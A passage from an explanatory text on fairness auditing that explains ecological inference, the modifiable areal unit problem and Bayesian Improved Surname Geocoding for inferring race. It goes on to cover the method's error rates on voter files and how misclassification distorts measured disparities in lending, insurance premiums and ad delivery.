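Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6(b − a) = −0.2, so b − a is about −0.33, or −33 percentage points. Adding them gives a + b = 1.2, so the rates are about 43% for B and 77% for A. This is the same as plotting approval rate against the share of B, drawing a straight line through the two areas, and extending it to areas where everyone belongs to one group.

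The auditor can also assume nothing and work out the extremes. In Area 1, at most 20 of the 50 approvals can have gone to A, so B got between 30 and 50. In Area 2, A could have received all 70, and B can't have received more than 20. Across both areas, B therefore got between 30 and 70 of the 120 approvals:

If B got 30, A got 90, and the gap is 30% − 90% = −60 points

If B got 70, A got 50, and the gap is 70% − 50% = +20 points

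The second case shows that the area pattern can be misleading. In Area 1, the lender approves 50 of 80 B applicants and none of the 20 A applicants. In Area 2, it approves all 20 B applicants and 50 of 80 A applicants. Group B has the higher approval rate in both areas, yet the area with more B applicants has the lower overall rate. The range from −60 to +20 is a simple example of bounds, the smallest and largest disparities that fit the data.

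The first two answers differ because they make opposite assumptions about the lender. One assumes that both groups are approved at the same rate within each area, so the whole gap comes from where people live. Goodman's regression assumes that each group's approval rate is the same in every area, so areas differ only because of who lives there. The table fits both assumptions. Data on more areas may count against Goodman's assumption if the points lie far from any straight line, but even a perfect line doesn't prove it, because approval could fall steadily as the share of B rises and still be the same for both groups within every area.

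*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows that the equal-rates method gives the right answer in large samples if the decision is unrelated to race within each area. It also gives an invented example in which the two are related. Group A makes up 70 of the 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in a poor one. The lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true gap, B minus A, is −10 points. Assuming equal rates gives about −18, and the straight line gives −115, which is impossible because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. An auditor who gets an impossible result can tell that the assumption is wrong, but the −33 in the earlier example looks plausible.

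### Size and borders

The answer also depends on where the borders run, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose Area 1 is the northern half of a square town and Area 2 the southern half, and that each consists of two blocks:

| Block | Group B | Group A | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| North-east | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| South-west | 20 | 30 | 40 |
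| South-east | 0 | 50 | 30 |

An auditor could equally well divide the town into west and east, use all four blocks or treat the town as one area. The applicants and decisions stay the same, but the estimated gap between B and A changes:

| Areas used | Equal rates within areas | Straight line | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and south | −12 | −33 | −60 to +20 |
| West and east | +8 | +50 | −40 to +80 |
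| Four blocks | −4 | −8 | −40 to +20 |
| Whole town | 0 | None | −80 to +80 |

Turning the border by 90 degrees reverses the sign of both estimates. Splitting areas into smaller ones never widens the possible range, and it narrows the range most when the small areas contain mainly one group. The north-west block has only B applicants, so the auditor knows exactly how many of them the lender approved. Surnames can add similar detail where areas are mixed.

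In the PredPol audit, using block groups hid some of the disparity. A block group contained 28 blocks on average, while a prediction covered about one. The reporters therefore checked individual blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 Census, their latest source of block-level data. In 89 of the 135, the most-targeted block had a larger Black or Latino share than the median block. About half would be expected if targeting were unrelated to composition. The same was true in 36 of the 46 majority-white block groups. In one of these, in Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. The 135 block groups were only 2% of those in the data.

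How an auditor groups the areas also matters, though it mattered less in the internet audit. When the reporters grouped areas by fixed cut-offs for the white share instead of dividing each city into quarters, the proportion of cities with a racial disparity fell from 66% to 60%.

### Services and policing delivered by place

When a system makes decisions about places, a difference between areas is itself a finding. Suppose the 50 and 70 in the first example are the percentages of nights on which police patrol each area, and the 200 people are residents. The average B resident then lives where police patrol on 54% of nights, compared with 66% for the average A resident. This gap of −12 points no longer depends on an assumption, because everyone in an area gets the same patrols.

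Auditing by neighbourhood works only for the part of the system that treats everyone in a place alike. Officers on patrol choose whom to stop, and they may choose differently by race within a block, so using neighbourhood data to audit stops rather than patrols risks the ecological fallacy. The people affected may also live elsewhere. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many of PredPol's predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in affluent, white neighbourhoods. The audit counted these towards the people living nearby, which made white residents look more heavily targeted than they were.

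Lenders mostly make decisions about individuals, so a low approval rate in a mostly Black area is a reason to examine the applications but is not yet a finding about Black applicants. The exception is redlining, where a lender avoids the whole area. White residents of the area lose out too, so comparing only individuals within it could miss the harm completely.

Even where the place is the right unit, people disagree about what a provider owes areas with different populations. The FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era 'Digital Equity Rules'* (2026) argues that the broadband rule would have forced companies to discriminate by protected characteristics. That could happen if a company chose which streets to upgrade by the race of their residents, but a company could also reduce the disparity without using any data on race, by upgrading its slowest lines first, wherever they are.

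## Inferring race from surname and address

In a mixed neighbourhood, an auditor can infer little about a person's group from their address alone, but a surname can narrow it down. Someone called Garcia in a half-Hispanic tract is very probably Hispanic, while a neighbour called Schneider probably isn't. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) turns this reasoning into a calculation. The standard version came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 2009, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). This version gives each person six probabilities that add up to 1, one each for white, Black, Hispanic (of any race), Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

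### The formula

Let r stand for a group, s for a surname and g for an area such as a census tract. The auditor starts with P(r | s), the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then brings in the address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ P(g | s)

The term P(g | r, s) is a problem. For a Black person named Johnson, it is the share of all Black Johnsons in the country who live in one particular tract, and no published table contains that. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all Black people who live there. This is correct only if surname and place are independent within a race, meaning that once the auditor knows someone's race, the surname gives no further clue to where that person lives. The denominator P(g | s) is the same for every group, so the auditor can drop it and rescale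 the results to add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r)

*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains that each term comes from a different census source. The Census Bureau's surname list supplies P(r | s). The ordinary tables of population by race supply P(g | r), the fraction of all people of that race who live in the area.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and 45% are white, and the tract is home to 0.01% of all Black Americans but only 0.002% of white Americans:

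| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(r given s), from the surname | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| P(g given r), from the tract | 0.00010 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.000050 | 0.000009 | 0.000002 |
| Product ÷ 0.000061 (the sum) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Based on the surname alone, the person is almost equally likely to be Black or white. A Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in this tract, so the address multiplies the odds that the person is Black rather than white by five.

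A calculation that uses the tract's own racial make-up must also divide by each group's share of the national population. White Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans, and both the surname shares and the tract's make-up already reflect this, so the calculation would otherwise count it twice. Given the national population in 2020, these figures imply a tract that is about one-third Black, one-third white and one-third other. Using those thirds, the probability that the person is Black is 0.82 again with the division and about 0.51 without it.

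The 0.82 describes a group of people, not an individual. If the method works, about 82 of every 100 people with this surname in this tract are Black, so an auditor who labels all of them Black will mislabel about 18 of every 100.

### The surname list

The newest list, from the 2020 Census, replaced a 2010 list of 162,254 surnames. Most of the accuracy tests below used the 2010 list. The U.S. Census Bureau has published such a list for every census since 1990, though its *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) notes that the 1990 figures came from a follow-up survey rather than the census. The Bureau altered the counts in the 2020 list to protect privacy, which made some negative. It offers one set of files with the negative numbers removed and another, for researchers, that keeps them.

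Surnames are more informative about some groups than others. The ten most common Hispanic surnames cover 14.2% of Hispanic people, while the ten most common among people who are white alone cover only 4.4%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). Many Asian surnames are also distinctive, but Black and white Americans share many surnames.

The list includes only surnames with at least 100 bearers, which leaves out about 10% of the population. For these people, standard software uses the national racial mix in place of surname data, so their probabilities are just the racial make-up of their area.

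*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that 12% of a sample of two million voters in Florida and North Carolina had a surname missing from the 2020 list. Hispanic voters made up about 31% of this group but 10% of voters with listed surnames. Double surnames such as Martinez-Vega can be missing from the list even when each half is common.

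### Who the method misreads

Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters report when they register, so researchers can check BISG's predictions against those records. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2023) ran BISG on the 2018 voter files, with party registration as an added input, and gave each voter the single most likely label.

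| Voters' own answer | Wrong label, Florida | Wrong label, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| All voters | 15.1% | 15.4% |

The overall error rate looks tolerable mainly because most voters in both states are white. The method labelled 25% of non-white voters in Florida and 32% in North Carolina as white, but it rarely assigned voters to a minority group they didn't belong to.

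Black people with common surnames are especially hard to identify. Names like Brown and Johnson barely distinguish Black from white Americans, so the prediction depends mostly on address, which suggests the wrong race for anyone who lives mainly among people of another race. Argyle and Barber found that the method mislabelled nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest tracts, and about half of those in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000. It mislabelled white voters most often in the poorest tracts.

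Dasanaike and Imai suggest that much of this link with income comes from the crude treatment of unlisted surnames, because better predictions for those surnames weakened the link substantially. But they tested this only on voters with unlisted surnames, and by their own figures more than 90% of Black voters in the two states have listed ones. The treatment of unlisted surnames can't explain errors for Black voters with listed surnames, such as Johnson.

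Marriage also causes errors. Women are much more likely than men to change their surname, so if an Asian woman marries a Mr Miller and takes his name, the method will classify her as white unless her address suggests otherwise. Argyle and Barber found that minority women were particularly difficult to classify.

The method almost never identifies people of mixed descent because hardly any surname or tract is mostly multiracial, so nearly everyone in the "other" row of the table got the wrong label. It has a similar problem with American Indians. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which applied BISG to injured workers in Washington State, left both groups out of its results because the estimates for them are less reliable. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a finding that existing datasets misclassified over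 80% of people who call themselves American Indian or Alaska Native, although those datasets used several methods, not only imputation.

Published accuracy figures can sound much better than this. For example, *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. Concordance is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability for that group than a random non-member. A Black voter with probabilities of 0.40 for Black and 0.55 for white may well rank above 93% of non-Black voters on the probability of being Black and still get the label "white". Both kinds of figure can be correct, but an auditor can't tell from the concordance how many labels will be wrong.

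Keeping each person's race probabilities instead of assigning a single label avoids some of the error. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) report in *ℓBISG* that single labels overstated the white share of Florida voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging everyone's probabilities understated it by 1.4. These figures measure error in the electorate's estimated racial make-up, but a measured disparity can still be too large or too small if the errors are related to the outcome.

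### First names, empty blocks and relatives next door

Most improvements to BISG deal with one particular weakness. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which dates from 2018, tackles the surnames that several groups share. It multiplies in P(f | r), the share of each group that has the person's first name:

P(r | s, f, g) is proportional to P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r)

Suppose the person in the worked example has a first name that is three times as common among white people as among the other two groups. The white product triples to 0.000027, the sum becomes 0.000079, and the probabilities change to 0.63 for Black, 0.34 for white and 0.03 for other. The 2020 Census made this adjustment much easier because the Bureau published first names by race for the first time. But BIFSG also assumes that first names are independent of surnames and places within each race. Dasanaike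 and Imai consider this doubtful, particularly for Asian Americans, because people of Chinese, Korean and Indian descent combine first names and surnames differently.

The method fails worse when the census counted nobody of a person's race in their block. P(g | r) is then zero for that race, so the final probability is zero too, however distinctive the name. *Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) gives the example of someone named Gutiérrez in a block with no recorded Hispanic residents. In the voter files of six Southern states, 20% of Asian voters lived in a block where the 2010 Census showed no Asian residents, while 1% of white voters lived in a block where it showed no white residents. These mismatches occur because people move, the census misses some people, and the Census Bureau alters small counts for privacy.

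The fully Bayesian version of BISG, fBISG, treats the census block counts as imperfect measurements. To each group's count in a block, it adds 1 plus the number of other people in the auditor's file whom the model currently assigns to that group and block. It repeats the assignment many times, so that each person's probabilities take account of their neighbours'. Suppose the census records only 40 residents in a block, all white, and a surname is 500 times as common among Hispanic people as in any other group. Ignoring the neighbours in the file, the weights in a five-group model are 500 × 1 for Hispanic, 1 × 41 for white and 1 for each of the other three groups. The probability of Hispanic is 500 / 544, or 92%, whereas standard BISG would give zero.

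Imai and colleagues tested this on about 38 million voters. The share of Asian voters with the wrong label fell from 50% to 40%, and the share of Black voters from 27% to 21%. Adding first and middle names and a longer surname list, all taken from voter files, reduced these to 30% and 18%. The error rate for the "other" group barely changed and stayed above 90%.

Neither change addresses the assumption that surname and place are independent within a race. Relatives often live near each other, and so do people with the same national origin. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while an Asian surname across the river in Manhattan is much more likely to be Chinese. They calculated every term of the formula from Florida's voter file and tested the result on the same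 voters, so any error had to come from the assumption. The statewide totals were within about 2% for each group, but BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it was off by at least a quarter.

Greengard and Gelman reduce the error with raking, an old survey technique that scales the cells of a table up or down until its totals match known figures. They take the number of voters with each surname in each county from the voter file, and the state's racial mix from a Census Bureau survey. For an individual voter, this means multiplying each racial group's probability by that group's statewide factor, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. With ordinary census inputs, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina.

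Raking applies the same factors everywhere in the state, so it can correct a general tendency to underestimate a group but not an error specific to one town. The method also needs a list of names and addresses for a whole population whose racial mix is known. Voter files meet that requirement, but a lender's customer list usually doesn't.

For unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai use a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They train a small neural network to predict the racial mix of listed surnames from these numbers and apply it to the unlisted ones. A second network uses full names and is trained on two million voters in four Southern states other than North Carolina. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share was 12.2 percentage points with standard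 BISG, 9.6 with the surname network and 3.0 with full names. Across all voters, the error fell only from 4.5 points to 4.0 because most voters' surnames were already on the list.

### Outside the United States

BISG needs a table of names by group and a count of each group in every small area. Few other countries have both.

Borrowing the American surname list would not solve the problem, because P(r | s) depends on how common each group is in the country as well as on naming customs. Brown is a common name among Black Americans, so the American list would greatly overstate the chance that a Brown in rural Scotland is Black. Even within the United States, the same surname can indicate different groups in different places. Imai and colleagues give the example of Santos, which is usually a Hispanic name but in some areas may belong to a Brazilian family, and the census counts Brazilian Americans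 as non-Hispanic.

ℓBISG, the list-based version by Chasalow and colleagues, doesn't need a table of names by group. The auditor starts with a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. These lists don't reliably show which group a person belongs to. For example, their language model put Lee on the Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore uses the lists only to sort all names into clusters of similar names, then uses geography to estimate how common each cluster is in each group.

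Suppose group A is 80% of one area and 20% of another, group B makes up the rest, and names from a certain cluster belong to 50% of people in the first area and 20% in the second. If a and b are the shares of each group with such a name, then:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.5

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2

The solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, someone with a name from this cluster has a 96% chance of belonging to A in the first area (0.48 / 0.50) and a 60% chance in the second (0.12 / 0.20). Solving for a and b this way uses the same arithmetic as Goodman's regression and has the same weakness, since it assumes that a and b do not vary between areas.

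On the Florida and North Carolina voter files, ℓBISG was about as accurate as standard BISG. Chasalow and colleagues also applied it to Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 United States census and to members of religious sects in Lebanon's voter register, for whom standard BISG would have had no table of names. An auditor can do without the area counts only if no member of one group has a name on another group's list. This rules out groups whose names overlap, such as the English and the Irish. An auditor also can't use the lists to distinguish groups whose names don't differ.

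### Health, credit, advertising and insurance

Health researchers were the first to use BISG and still rely on it. They have applied it to members of health plans and to people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. In the study of medical debt, a credit bureau ran BISG on borrowers' names and addresses because credit reports do not record race.

In the best-known legal use, the CFPB and the Department of Justice reached a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial in 2013 over racial disparities in the price of its loans. Car lenders generally don't record borrowers' race, so the government inferred it, partly with BISG. *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (CFPB, 2014) describes the bureau's approach. The bureau brought similar cases against other car lenders between 2014 and 2016.

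Critics doubted that inferred race could support penalties of this size, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The error rates partly support that objection, especially for deciding which individual borrowers should be paid. They matter less for an estimate about a large group, which doesn't require every borrower's label to be right.

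The CFPB has much less legal basis for using BISG in 2026. Comparing average prices between inferred groups is most useful for showing disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer covers. Lenders that still test themselves have few alternatives to BISG for studying racial disparities in car loans or credit cards.

Greengard and Gelman note that experts used BISG to infer voters' race in federal voting rights cases, and that a federal appeals court upheld its use.

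Meta adopted BISG after a settlement with the Department of Justice and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. In January 2023 it announced a system that uses a BISG-based algorithm to reduce racial bias in who sees advertisements. This goes further than an audit because the inferred probabilities affect what the system does next. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes another way to use BISG to measure algorithmic bias. It also reports the criticism that the race and ethnicity categories are too broad to show groups with distinct disadvantages, a criticism that would also apply to Meta's system.

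Insurance is the newer field. Regulators worry that insurers' predictive models and outside consumer data could lead to unfair discrimination, but insurers often have no record of their customers' race. Xin and colleagues list two state measures that envisage inferring race: New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 and a testing framework under Colorado's law SB21-169. The Colorado framework was still a draft in March 2026.

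## How errors in inferred race distort a measured disparity

A method that predicts most people's race correctly can still mismeasure a disparity, because the error in the disparity depends on which people it misclassifies as well as how many. If most of the Black applicants it misclassifies as white were approved for loans, the measured gap in approval rates will be too wide, even if such mistakes are rare.

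### Two estimates from one set of predictions

Take again the lender who approves 50 of 100 applicants in the mostly-B Area 1 and 70 of 100 in the mostly-A Area 2. Suppose the auditor now also knows the surnames and sorts them into those typical of B and all others, which makes four cells:

| Cell | Group B | Group A | Approved | Approval rate | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, typical B surname | 68 | 2 | 30 | 43% | 97% |
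| Area 1, other surname | 12 | 18 | 20 | 67% | 40% |
| Area 2, typical B surname | 14 | 1 | 8 | 53% | 93% |
| Area 2, other surname | 6 | 79 | 62 | 73% | 7% |

The auditor knows the chances in the last column, which BISG would supply, but not who belongs to B. To keep the example simple, we assume these chances are exactly right.

A thresholded estimate gives each person a single label and then compares the labelled groups. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone with a typical B surname gets the label B and everyone else gets A:

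B: (30 + 8) ÷ (70 + 15) = 38 / 85 = 44.7%

A: (20 + 62) ÷ (30 + 85) = 82 / 115 = 71.3%

B minus A = about −27 points

A weighted estimate counts each person partly in both groups. Each approval in the second cell, for example, adds 0.4 to B's total and 0.6 to A's:

B: 30 × 0.971 + 20 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.933 + 62 × 0.071 = 49 approvals for 100 people

A: 120 − 49 = 71 approvals for 100 people

B minus A = about −22 points

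The labels are right for 179 of the 200 applicants, or almost 90%, which is better than BISG usually manages. But the two estimates differ by five points, and both could be wrong, because the auditor can't see how the lender divided the approvals within each cell. Here are three possibilities that fit the table:

| Within cells, the lender | B's approvals, by cell | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both groups at the same rate | about 49 in all | −22 |
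| Favours A | 28 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 43 | −34 |
| Favours B | 30 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 53 | −14 |

The auditor would calculate −27 and −22 in all three cases. Both estimates are too small in the second case and too large in the third.

### The error in the weighted estimate

In the second cell, the weighted estimate assigns B 8 of the 20 approvals because B makes up 40% of the applicants there. If the lender favours A and approves only 5 applicants from B, the estimate for B is three approvals too high. Over all four cells, the estimate assigns B six approvals that went to A. B's estimated rate is therefore 6 points too high and A's is 6 points too low, so the measured gap is 12 points smaller than the true gap.

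Chen and colleagues proved that, with accurate probabilities and a large sample, this is the only way the weighted estimate can go wrong. Their formula for group B is:

Error in B's weighted rate = −(average covariance within cells) ÷ (B's share of all applicants)

The covariance in a cell is the share of its people who are both in B and approved, minus the product of the share in B and the share approved. In the second cell that is 5/30 − (12/30 × 20/30) = −0.10. The average over the four cells, weighted by size, is about −0.03. Since B is half of all applicants, the error is 0.03 ÷ 0.5 = 0.06, the same 6 points.

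The direction of the error is fairly easy to predict. If group A does better than group B among people with the same surname type and area, the weighted estimate understates the disparity. If group B does better, the estimate overstates it. The error is zero if race is unrelated to the decision among people with the same surname type and area.

Chen and colleagues point out that this last condition holds automatically when the race predictions use every input that the decision system uses, because everyone in a cell then gets the same decision. BISG uses only surname and location, while a credit model also uses income and existing debts, which can differ between Black and white neighbours who are both called Johnson. In lending, BISG is therefore more likely to understate the gap than to overstate it. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity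 in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, cite a study of small-business loans in which the weighted BISG estimate of the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers inferred race from images.

### Why single labels often exaggerate

Thresholding causes a different error. The 18 B applicants who get the label A in the example all come from the two cells with the highest approval rates, 67% and 73%. Those who keep the label B come from the cells with rates of 43% and 53%. So even if the lender approves both groups at the same rate within every cell, labelling turns a true gap of −22 into a measured gap of −27.

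In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 applicants belong to A, and nobody in a poor one, where 70 of 100 belong to B. The true gap is −40 points. An auditor who labels people by the majority in their neighbourhood gets −100, because every approved applicant counts as A and every refused one as B. The weighted estimate gives the correct −40.

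Inferred labels also exaggerate the gap when members of B do better than their neighbours from A, because mislabelling counts some of B's best results as A's. In Chen and colleagues' example from the discussion of the ecological fallacy, the true gap is −10 points, but the gap measured with inferred labels is −46.

Within a single area, however, errors in the labels usually shrink the measured gap. Chasalow and colleagues show this for cases where surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. The measured gap is then smaller than the true gap by a proportion equal to the sum of two error rates: the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and the share of people labelled B who belong to A. In Area 1 these are 12/30 and 2/70, or 43% in total, so a true gap of 42 points within the area would be measured as 24 points. Whether the overall gap is understated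 or overstated depends on whether this shrinkage is larger or smaller than the exaggeration from sorting people by area.

The exaggeration was larger in American mortgage data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the lender had recorded the applicant's race. The public records leave out surnames, so they predicted race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, and the study therefore tests the two kinds of estimate more than it tests BISG.

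The thresholded approval rate was about right for white applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so it overstated both gaps. The error tended to grow as the researchers raised the cut-off from 50% to 90%. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and those who still got one lived in the most segregated tracts, where Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates than members of the same groups elsewhere. Keeping only confident predictions can therefore make the estimate worse. But a low cut-off isn't reliable either. It was more accurate here only because two errors partly cancelled.

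In the same data, the weighted estimate understated the gaps between white and Black applicants and between white and Hispanic applicants. The formula predicts this error because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved at higher rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The weighted estimate of the gap between white and Asian applicants was only slightly too small, while the thresholded estimate could be too large or too small.

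The true disparity can be larger than both estimates, as Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy found. They took 54,248 applications for home loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023, with real decisions, addresses and reported race, and gave each applicant a random surname typical of their race. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants'. The estimates of this ratio from single labels and from weights were both closer to 100%, and with ordinary census proportions the weighted estimate was typically off by 10.6 percentage points.

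Part of the problem was that the census describes residents, not applicants. Hispanic people were 45% of the area's population but 17% of applicants, and Black people were 6% of the population but 3% of applicants. About half of the applicants earned over $200,000. Because of this mismatch, BISG starts from the wrong proportions, and even its probabilities are inaccurate. The invented surnames limit what the test can show, because a real surname may indicate class or national origin as well as race.

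BISG tends to mislabel Black people in wealthy areas, so the Black people it identifies correctly are poorer, on average, than Black people in general. This can also distort a measured disparity, because income affects many of the outcomes that auditors study.

Better predictions can reduce this problem. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave language models each voter's full name and location. At best, the models labelled 83.8% of voters correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG with additional name data, but they still mislabelled about one voter in six. Using the models also reduced the bias related to neighbourhood income in estimates of racial gaps.

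### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

Fair-lending analysts often use a regression instead of comparing two averages so they can adjust for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues tested the effect of using inferred labels for race in such a regression. They used 1.85 million licensed drivers from the voter file in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes, all of whom had reported their race or ethnicity. They inferred the labels with BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG, and assigned each voter the most likely one.

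Their confusion matrix, shown here in thousands of voters, compares the labels with the voters' own answers:

| Proxy label | Reported Asian | Reported Black | Reported Hispanic | Reported other | Reported white | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 26.8 |
| Black | 1.8 | 280.5 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 82.0 | 379.7 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 2.8 | 74.5 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 100.7 |
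| Other | 4.1 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 36.7 |
| White | 6.5 | 140.1 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 1,126.3 | 1,308.0 |
| All | 31.5 | 433.8 | 93.8 | 54.6 | 1,238.2 | 1,851.9 |

Of the voters the proxy labelled Black, 73.9% had said they were Black (280,500 of 379,700). But it correctly labelled only 64.7% of the voters who had said they were Black (280,500 of 433,800). Xin and colleagues report the first figure as the accuracy for Black voters, but the second shows how many Black voters the proxy missed. The first is higher because the proxy labelled 140,000 Black voters as white but only 82,000 white voters as Black.

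The researchers then gave each voter a monthly car insurance premium. These came from a comparison website that publishes averages by ZIP code, age and gender for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They calculated how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month:

| Group | With reported race | Label mixing alone | With proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
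| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group, then compared the proxy groups. This shows how much of the gap disappears just because the labelled groups are mixed. About 22% of the voters labelled Black are white, which lowers that group's average to $2.08 above the average for white voters. About 11% of the voters labelled white are Black, and they and others mislabelled as white raise that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the labelled groups is therefore $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71.

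Xin and colleagues prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups if, among other conditions, the mistakes between each pair of groups balance out. They describe the mistakes between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but this overstates the balance, since there were 140,000 in one direction and 82,000 in the other. The $1.71 doesn't depend on the proof because it comes directly from the table.

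With the real premiums, the measured gap was $3.42, twice what mixing alone would give and 29% above the gap with reported race. The proxy's errors inflate the gap because its labels partly reflect where people live, and premiums also vary by location. White voters in mostly Black ZIP codes are more likely than other white voters to be labeled Black, and they also pay those ZIP codes' higher premiums. Black voters in mostly white ZIP codes pay lower premiums and are more likely than other Black voters to be labeled white.

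A comparison of the 100 ZIP codes supports this explanation. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the statewide proportion, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The remaining labelling errors were related to premiums even after the researchers adjusted for racial make-up, family income, poverty and unemployment.

Adjusting the regression did not remove the exaggeration either. After adjustment for age and gender, the Black–white gap was $2.55 with reported race and $3.26 with the proxy. Adding the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these to $1.74 and $2.27, so the proxy still overstated the gap by about 30%. The adjusted Asian and Hispanic gaps were nearly the same with either measure. An auditor who had only the proxy would have overestimated the Black–white gap every time, although Xin and colleagues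 emphasise that proxies shrink disparities towards the majority.

An error of this size could change the outcome of a regulatory test. Under Colorado's 2023 draft rules for life insurers, a statistically significant disparity above a set size would lead to further testing of the data behind it.

The 30% shouldn't be applied to other audits. The premiums are area averages, so people in the data may not have paid the amounts assigned to them. Race can affect these premiums only through ZIP code, age and gender, and the proxy also uses location, so the geographic mechanism has an unusually large effect. If prices also reflected each person's driving record and credit, the exaggeration might be smaller, and mixing might matter more.

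### Audits of advertisement delivery

When an employer advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm decides which members of the chosen audience see the advertisement. To test that algorithm for bias, outside researchers run two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, such as one for hip-hop and one for music in general. Factors that affect both equally, such as who is online, then can't explain a difference between them. If the share of Black people among those who saw each advertisement differs by more than chance would explain, the algorithm has treated the two advertisements differently.

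Researchers auditing ad delivery need to know the race of their audience, but the platform gives them only totals. They have mostly used voter files from the few states that record race. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) examines what would happen if auditors elsewhere built their audiences with BISG.

Suppose the audience has 15,000 Black and 15,000 white members, and a neutral advertisement reaches 6.5% of each group. A job advertisement reaches 13% fewer Black members and 13% more white members than the neutral one, so about 848 Black and 1,102 white people see it. Its viewers are therefore 43.5% Black, compared with 50% for the neutral advertisement. This 6.5-point skew is far too large to be due to chance.

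With BISG and a 50% cut-off, half of the North Carolina voters labelled Black in the researchers' sample were not Black, and most of those were white. Among the voters labelled white, 14% were Black. With these error rates, people labelled Black would be 47.8% of those who saw the job advertisement. The auditor would measure a skew of 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, and so would miss the real skew.

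Imana and colleagues prove that in their model, inference errors always make a real skew look smaller and never create one where none exists. In their simulations, an auditor was most likely to miss a skew when the audience was small. With an audience of 10,000, an auditor using inferred race would miss true skews of roughly 4 to 13 points that were detectable with reported race. A higher BISG cut-off helped here, unlike in the mortgage test, because fewer people in the audience were mislabelled. However, it also leaves many people without a label, which makes it harder to build a large enough audience.

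The correction they propose adjusts the totals that the platform reports:

1. The auditor runs BISG on a voter file with reported race, to measure what share of each labelled group really belongs to another group.
2. From those error rates and the platform's totals, the auditor works out the general delivery rate and the size of the skew.
3. These give the likely number of Black and white people among those who saw each advertisement, under either label.
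4. The auditor repeats the significance test with the corrected numbers.

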